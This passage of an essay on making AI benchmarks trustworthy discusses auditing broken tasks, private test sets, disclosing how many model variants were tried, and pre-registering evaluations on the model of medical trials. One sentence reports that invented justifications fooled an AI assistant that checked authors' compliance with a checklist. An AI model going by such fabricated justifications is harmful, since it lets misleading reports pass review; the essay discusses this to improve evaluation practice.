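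The audit is the main expense. OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If each review took an hour and engineers were paid $100 an hour, the 1,430 reviews would cost $143,000. That is a lot for a university but little for a leading lab, and one audit serves every model tested on the benchmark. Developers could reasonably object that the next model could learn the tests' hidden requirements from a published list. The benchmark's owner could release only its verdicts at first and publish the details when it retires the benchmark.

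Testing models on new, private questions removes most contamination, and rerunning the winner on them removes the luck that helped it come first. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that Ganhotra mentions, sorts problems by date, so a tester can choose ones that appeared after a model's training. But someone has to keep writing or collecting questions, and a new set may be harder than the old one, which makes scores difficult to compare over time.

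Developers' stronger objection is that errors in a secret test may go unnoticed for years. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro only because it could read them. An independent auditor could inspect a secret test's questions in confidence, and the test's owner could publish each set of questions when it introduces the next.

**Counting the variants** is the easiest remedy in principle, because a developer only has to keep a log. It is also the closest to what registration did for heart trials. Voluntary disclosure doesn't seem to be enough. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. It offers a reporting checklist that includes how researchers selected their results. However, a checklist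 is easy to game. In an experiment at the 2024 NeurIPS conference (cited in You et al.), invented justifications could fool an AI assistant that helped authors comply with a checklist.

Developers can also object that a raw count of runs is misleading. A company may run a model thousands of times while fixing bugs, or repeat each test 20 times and report the average, which is good practice. The useful number is how many different models, prompts and settings the company could have chosen its published score from, though disclosing even that may give competitors information about its methods.

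A stronger version would have the developer register its final test with the benchmark's owner beforehand, naming the model version, the harness and the number of attempts. The developer could still practise privately on a public benchmark and register only when it liked the result, so registration and private testing work much better together. If only the owner can run the benchmark, the owner sees every attempt and can publish the full list.

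Critics would probably object that fixed plans slow launches and discourage experiments. Companies often change a model in the last hours before release, so a registry would have to accept dated amendments. Fixed plans may not discourage experiments, however. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

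Medicine also had a way to enforce registration that AI lacks. In the 2000s, many leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and researchers needed to publish in those journals. An AI company can publish any score on its own website. Benchmark owners could refuse to list unregistered results, and large customers could refuse to consider them when choosing a supplier, but both would have to accept leaving some of the most impressive scores out of their comparisons.
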